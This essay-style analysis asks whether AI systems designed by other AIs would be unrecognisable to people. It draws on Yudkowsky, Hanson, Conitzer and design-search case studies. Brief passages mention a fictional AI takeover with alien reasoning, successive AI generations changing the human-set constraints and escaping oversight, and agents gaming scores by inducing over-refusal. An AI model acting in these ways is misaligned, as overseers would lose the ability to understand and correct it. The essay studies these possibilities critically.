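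1. People cannot predict the exact output of a designer smarter than they are.
2. Output that people cannot predict tends to be different in kind from human work.
3. AI systems will become smarter designers of AI than people are.
4. Nothing will hold their designs to human forms.

So AI systems designed by AI will be unrecognisable to people.

The four premises support only a weaker conclusion, that AI-designed AI will tend to rest on unfamiliar ideas. Experts can learn new categories, so a design that is different in kind when it appears may later become familiar. Moshkovitz, for example, may still come to understand the bizarre code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A design would probably have to be opaque as well as different in kind to be unrecognisable.

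### What people can predict about a smarter player

The safest of the four premises is that people cannot predict a smarter designer exactly, but this does not imply that the designs will be alien to them, because exact prediction fails between equals too. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that to predict an opponent's every move he would have to reproduce the opponent's errors and limitations as well as the good moves, which takes more than equal skill. Two architects of the same ability could not draw each other's next house, yet nobody concludes that their houses will be alien to each other.

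Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, also lists what he could predict about Kasparov. Kasparov will win, and he is more likely to open with the king's pawn than to push the king's knight's pawn two squares. He will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. He will probably not leave his queen where a weak player can take it, though Yudkowsky expects to sometimes be wrong about this, because he may have missed the reason for the sacrifice.

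Such guesses can be judged by their calibration and by how well they separate truth from falsehood. Suppose two people take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets one wrong, and the other is 80% sure and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, because their confidence matches how often they are right, but the first separates truth from falsehood better. An expert might likewise have no chance of naming a machine's next design and still be right nine times out of ten about whether it will be a refinement.

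Yampolskiy argues for unpredictability, but a result he cites makes it more plausible that people could predict whether a smarter designer's work will be a refinement or different in kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description, even though their details can be worked out only by running them step by step. This is only an analogy, since a designer is not a physical process of that sort, but "refinement" and "different in kind" are coarse descriptions too.

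### Why an unpredictable design may still be a refinement

Yudkowsky's own example in *Belief in Intelligence* shows that unpredictable output need not be unfamiliar in kind. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. If the route has ten junctions with three exits each, there are 3¹⁰ possible routes, and a passenger who doesn't know the way could give each a probability of only 1 in 59,049. But at every junction the driver can only turn left, turn right or go straight on.

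The NASNet cell is a larger-scale example of the same thing, since all 10³⁵ candidates combined the same 13 familiar operations. So the second premise doesn't follow from the first.

*Searching for Surprise*, a paper on computer creativity, defines surprise as a violated expectation and separates it from novelty, so a new and valuable result may also surprise nobody. Anyone who repeated Thompson's experiment today would half expect a circuit that exploits stray physical effects, though they still could not predict the exact circuit.

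Defenders can reply that the second premise describes a tendency, and that the air conditioner in *Strong uncontainability* is a better comparison than chess players and taxi drivers. But the air conditioner was foreign to people of the tenth century because of the physics it used. If they had known the physics, they might still have failed to predict the machine, but it would have been an ordinary surprise. So the premise should be that a designer with concepts people lack will tend to produce designs that are different in kind. This version is much more believable but much harder to establish, because someone has to show that the designer has such concepts. The attempt to extract them from AlphaZero produced suggestive results but no clear example.

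Yudkowsky's 2008 essays do not go as far as the second premise. The surprising move in them is a queen sacrifice with "a better rationale than I realized", which a weak player could presumably follow once someone explained it. His later work comes closer. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about an AI takeover, where the AI comes to think in "a language in which the content differs" from human language, much as scientific terms differ from folk theory. Conitzer notes that the AI's actual moves in the story are rather mundane, and supposes that this is mostly to keep the story convincing.

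Some people think that human intelligence is universal, meaning that people may be slow but can eventually understand anything, including any machine's design. Conitzer, a computer scientist, doubts this and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people grasp intuitively, even though they can calculate the result of any experiment. He imagines an alien with a poor feel for ordinary mechanics that could predict the result of every mechanical experiment but never think of the wheel. On this view, people might be able to check each step of an AI's design without seeing what else the idea behind it makes possible.

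### Whether AI systems will become better designers of AI

Whether AI systems will out-design people depends partly on what counts as designing AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes architectures, optimisers, search algorithms, chips, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. It also includes better data and teams of AI agents that divide the work, either of which could improve a system without changing its architecture.

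The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, expects that improvements in AI that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design will remain human work for the foreseeable future. He argues that current systems pursue objectives people supply, and asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He also compares self-improving AI to the attempt to build a living cell from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

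The comparison with the cell is a good warning about runaway self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that helps with research from a sustained process that needs little human direction, and it describes the evidence for the latter as uncertain. But the argument about unrecognisable designs doesn't require a self-sustaining process. Human engineers at a company could ask an AI system for one strange architecture and build it.

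Klainerman's question about the loss function is harder to answer. Part of the answer is that a score can reward an idea without describing it. AutoML-Zero's search was scored on classifying images, and it found gradient descent. Thompson's circuit used analogue timing, which was not part of its score. These discoveries are small compared with calculus, though, and gradient descent was already known.

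As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its own environment. It did so from a single prompt with no details. When he asked for a better model, it tried and tested various improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, which he attributes mostly to its small scale. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but says this does not show that it can come up with radically new ideas. He adds that researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea just by trying many things.

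AI systems may well first overtake human designers by trial and error, since they can run thousands of experiments in the time a person runs ten. This would make the third premise true but give little support to the second. A designer that succeeds by testing more variations on known methods will mostly produce refinements, as the agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments did.

### Who or what could hold designs to human forms

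At present, people choose which machine-made designs to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that people decide which of AlphaEvolve's algorithms to deploy and that they validate AlphaChip's layouts. Google's engineers chose a readable formula for scheduling jobs over a reinforcement learning system, partly because they found it easier to debug. Most buyers of complicated machinery have similar reasons to prefer something their own staff can repair.

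This control depends on people being willing to turn down a design that performs well. Conitzer compares their decision to that of a judge setting bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers are unlikely to reject a superhuman system's arguments for an even more capable successor. Competition would add to the pressure, because a company that insisted on readable designs might fall behind one that did not. The readable option is sometimes also the better one, however, as with the scheduling formula.

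Human influence could also fade gradually. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes a pattern in which people specify the first system, the constraints and the tests, and AI processes then propose and try out successors. If the successors may also change the constraints, each generation could move a little further from what people specified. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not go this far, because its designers kept the outer loop fixed.

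### Recognising function in an unfamiliar machine

Even without human control, the work that a machine has to do limits the forms it can take. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), the source of the idea that someone could make sense of an alien machine's pipes and cables without knowing what the machine was for. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Whatever the makers want, they will want it for longer than an instant. So they can use parts that keep their shape, and hard metal keeps its shape.
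2. It is often cheaper to generate force in one place and distribute it than to generate it everywhere. So the makers have a use for something that transmits force.
3. Nearly all randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other. Wheels that mesh are therefore strong evidence that something selected them for transmitting force.

An observer can recognise that the gears solve a small problem without understanding the larger one. This inference assumes that the makers' goals are fairly stable. Yudkowsky says that if their goals changed at random from moment to moment and place to place, they would be as likely to produce desk dust as a gearbox. He also concedes that not every possible designer would face these small problems.

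One reader of the essay objected that biological evolution has also built gears, electrical generators and conductors, so their presence doesn't prove that anyone intelligent made them. That objection matters little here, because the question is whether people can tell what a part does. Another reader pointed out that a bomb works by flying apart. An observer who calls gears well made because they hold together has already guessed at their purpose, and the guess could be wrong.

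A third reader thought the inference works only to the extent that the maker and the observer are at similar stages of development. This seems the most serious limit, because an observer can't recognise the solution to a problem without knowing that the problem exists. A medieval smith could work out what a gear does, but would probably mistake a superconducting cable for an odd rope.

The cases also suggest that people can understand a design only if its parts do separate jobs. Researchers who probed AlphaZero found layers where they could read off king safety and mobility. Those who studied Thompson's circuit could say what several of its parts did, but could not explain its timing. In NASA's evolved antenna, by contrast, no single bend has a separate job. A program may not need these divisions, though people need them to understand their own machines.

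An AI system designed by another AI would still have to take in information, store some of it and change what it stores, and people could look for whatever does each. They might well find a memory but be unable to interpret its contents. The system would then be partly opaque but not unrecognisable.

### Two readings of the record

Sceptics can point to many refinements. AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion, AlphaDev's missing instruction, the Lion optimiser and the two gravitational-wave detectors with clear precedents all improve on ideas people already had, and experts learned to use or explain them within months. Klainerman stresses that AlphaZero improved within a learning framework designed by people.

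Defenders can use the same fact to argue the opposite. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* notes that architecture search and related methods work inside spaces that people specify. If people chose the parts and the program only arranged them, the result was bound to look like a refinement, and it tells us little about what a free and generally intelligent designer would do. Most of the designers in these cases were narrow programs such as AlphaChip, which could only place macros on a grid.

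The defenders have a point about NASNet, but their explanation doesn't cover searches with fewer restrictions. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematics and arrived at textbook methods. OpenAI's unnamed model could use any mathematics, and its result on the Riemann zeta function appears to combine two existing methods. Thompson's circuit, the code in the Unique Games proof and perhaps the learning rule Disco57 were stranger, and they also came from searches with few restrictions. Looser search spaces seem to allow stranger designs without making them typical.

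### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from one of these programs. They had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* as a book in 2013. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson thought a system's basic architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies.

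Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessor and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without the kind of self-improvement he had expected to be necessary. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

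Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting methods and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought that a system with abilities as broad as the whole economy would need a complicated combination of many tools, and that finding another simple tool was hardly evidence either way. He considered the complexity of broad systems better evidence, and the human brain was his best example.

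Hanson was right that success in one game is weak evidence of breadth, and the language models of 2026 are a better test of his view than AlphaGo Zero was. But Yudkowsky had shown that a machine could do without at least one large body of human knowledge. Their dispute was about speed and breadth, so it doesn't settle whether designs by something smarter than people would differ in kind from human ones. AlphaGo Zero is mixed evidence on that question, because it learned without human Go knowledge but rediscovered much of it.

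### What a count of the cases can show

The disagreement between sceptics and defenders is partly about arithmetic, and an example with invented numbers makes it easier to see. Suppose that ten independent cases contain eight refinements and two designs that are different in kind. One hypothesis is that designers smarter than people tend to produce designs that are different in kind. Because the ten designers were narrow, even this hypothesis allows that each result had a 0.7 chance of being a refinement. The rival hypothesis is that smarter designers mostly refine, and it puts the chance at 0.9. The ratio of the two likelihoods, with the rival on top, is

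(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.7⁸ × 0.3²) ≈ 0.83.

A ratio above 1 would favour the rival hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours the different-in-kind hypothesis. At 0.83, the count is only weak evidence for the latter. Someone who began at 50% would end up about 55% confident in the different-in-kind hypothesis, even though eight of the ten cases were refinements.

A design that is different in kind carries more weight than a refinement. Each refinement multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, while each design that is different in kind divides it by 3, so it takes more than four refinements to cancel one such design.

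Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Ratio |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.83 |
| Nine refinements out of ten | 3.2 |
| Seven refinements out of ten | 0.22 |
| Different-in-kind hypothesis gives refinements 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Different-in-kind hypothesis gives refinements 0.3 | 134 |
| Both hypotheses give refinements 0.9 | 1 |

The eight refinements would nearly refute the different-in-kind hypothesis if it had predicted few refinements even from narrow designers. But they would be no evidence either way if, as the defenders say, the search spaces forced refinements whichever hypothesis was true. The ratio is also sensitive to how doubtful cases are classified. Moving just one to the other column changes it by a factor of almost four, and both Thompson's circuit and Disco57 could go in either column.

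Real cases are also not independent. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev came from one company and share much of their method. If ten related cases are only as informative as five independent ones in the same proportions, the ratio moves from 0.83 to 0.91, closer to 1, the value for no evidence.

### Selection and hindsight

These cases are not a random sample. Journalists wrote about Move 37 and ignored thousands of ordinary moves, and companies have little reason to announce that a search found nothing. OpenAI's October release covered fewer than a tenth of the problems its model had attempted. Georgiev and colleagues, unusually, reported AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes.

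If every design that is different in kind becomes known but only a quarter of the refinements do, the reported cases should include many designs that are different in kind. Refinements would make up about 37% of reported cases on the different-in-kind hypothesis and 69% on its rival. Finding eight refinements in ten reported cases would then be strong evidence for the rival, because that result would be about 37 times as likely if the rival were true. A sceptic can therefore argue that most reported cases are refinements even though refinements are less likely to be reported.

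Hindsight makes machine designs seem less surprising than they were. Once someone has explained a design, its precedents are easy to see, and people forget that nobody had put them together. Schut and colleagues said that any description of AlphaZero's plans in words will resemble existing ideas. The designs that researchers manage to explain are also probably the more familiar ones, and Krenn's team explained only three of its detectors in detail.

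If experts come to describe half of the designs that are different in kind as refinements, the chances of a case being called a refinement rise to 0.85 and 0.95 under the two hypotheses. The ratio in the original example then falls to 0.27, which favours the different-in-kind hypothesis. With both biases at these strengths, the ratio is about 1.3. The biases nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen, and nobody has measured either one. A longer list of famous cases would have the same problem.

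### Forecasts made before the search

A better test would have experts record their forecasts before a search begins. It could run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the task, the evaluator and the search space, along with a list of the ideas that experts already use for the task.
2. Experts give a probability that the best design will refine something on the list, and another that specialists will be able to explain it within, say, six months.
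3. The organisers run the search and keep all the results, including dull ones and failures.
4. Other experts classify the designs without knowing the forecasts, and with human designs mixed in so that they cannot tell which came from a machine.
5. The organisers score the forecasts. A common penalty is the squared error, so a forecast of 90% for a refinement costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

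They would then repeat the test with stronger designers and wider search spaces. If the second premise is true, the share of designs that are different in kind should rise as the designers improve, a trend that a single round could not show, however surprising its results.

The forecasters would first have to agree on what they are forecasting. Conitzer describes a working group, at an event in October 2026, that tried to list the conditions under which people should allow AI to improve itself. The proposals ranged from fixing security holes, through preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes, to gaining a deep understanding of how to make more advanced AI serve humanity and the world. He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind and separates three: stronger versions of today's AI, AI that acts in the physical world but reasons in terms people understand,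 and AI that reasons in concepts people can't follow. Some people may expect the second outcome and rule out the third, but Conitzer is "not sure how one would argue such a case."

Some existing forecasts come close to this test. AlphaGo's network put Move 37 at 1 in 10,000 before the search chose it, although that forecast covered one move rather than a kind of move. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted that agents might raise their scores by making a model refuse too many requests, but they didn't know which method would do it. In 2017, Yudkowsky similarly asked Hanson's side to write down their assumption if they now believed that the real world was too hard for AI to learn quickly, and to watch for evidence against it. Yudkowsky also admitted that AlphaGo had progressed faster than he would have bet.

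Two forecasts from 2026 concern the kind of work AI will produce. According to Klainerman, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and "insightful definitions". Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible and expects new concepts to remain human work. To settle the disagreement, they would have to agree on a date and on judges who can tell insightful definitions from merely useful ones.
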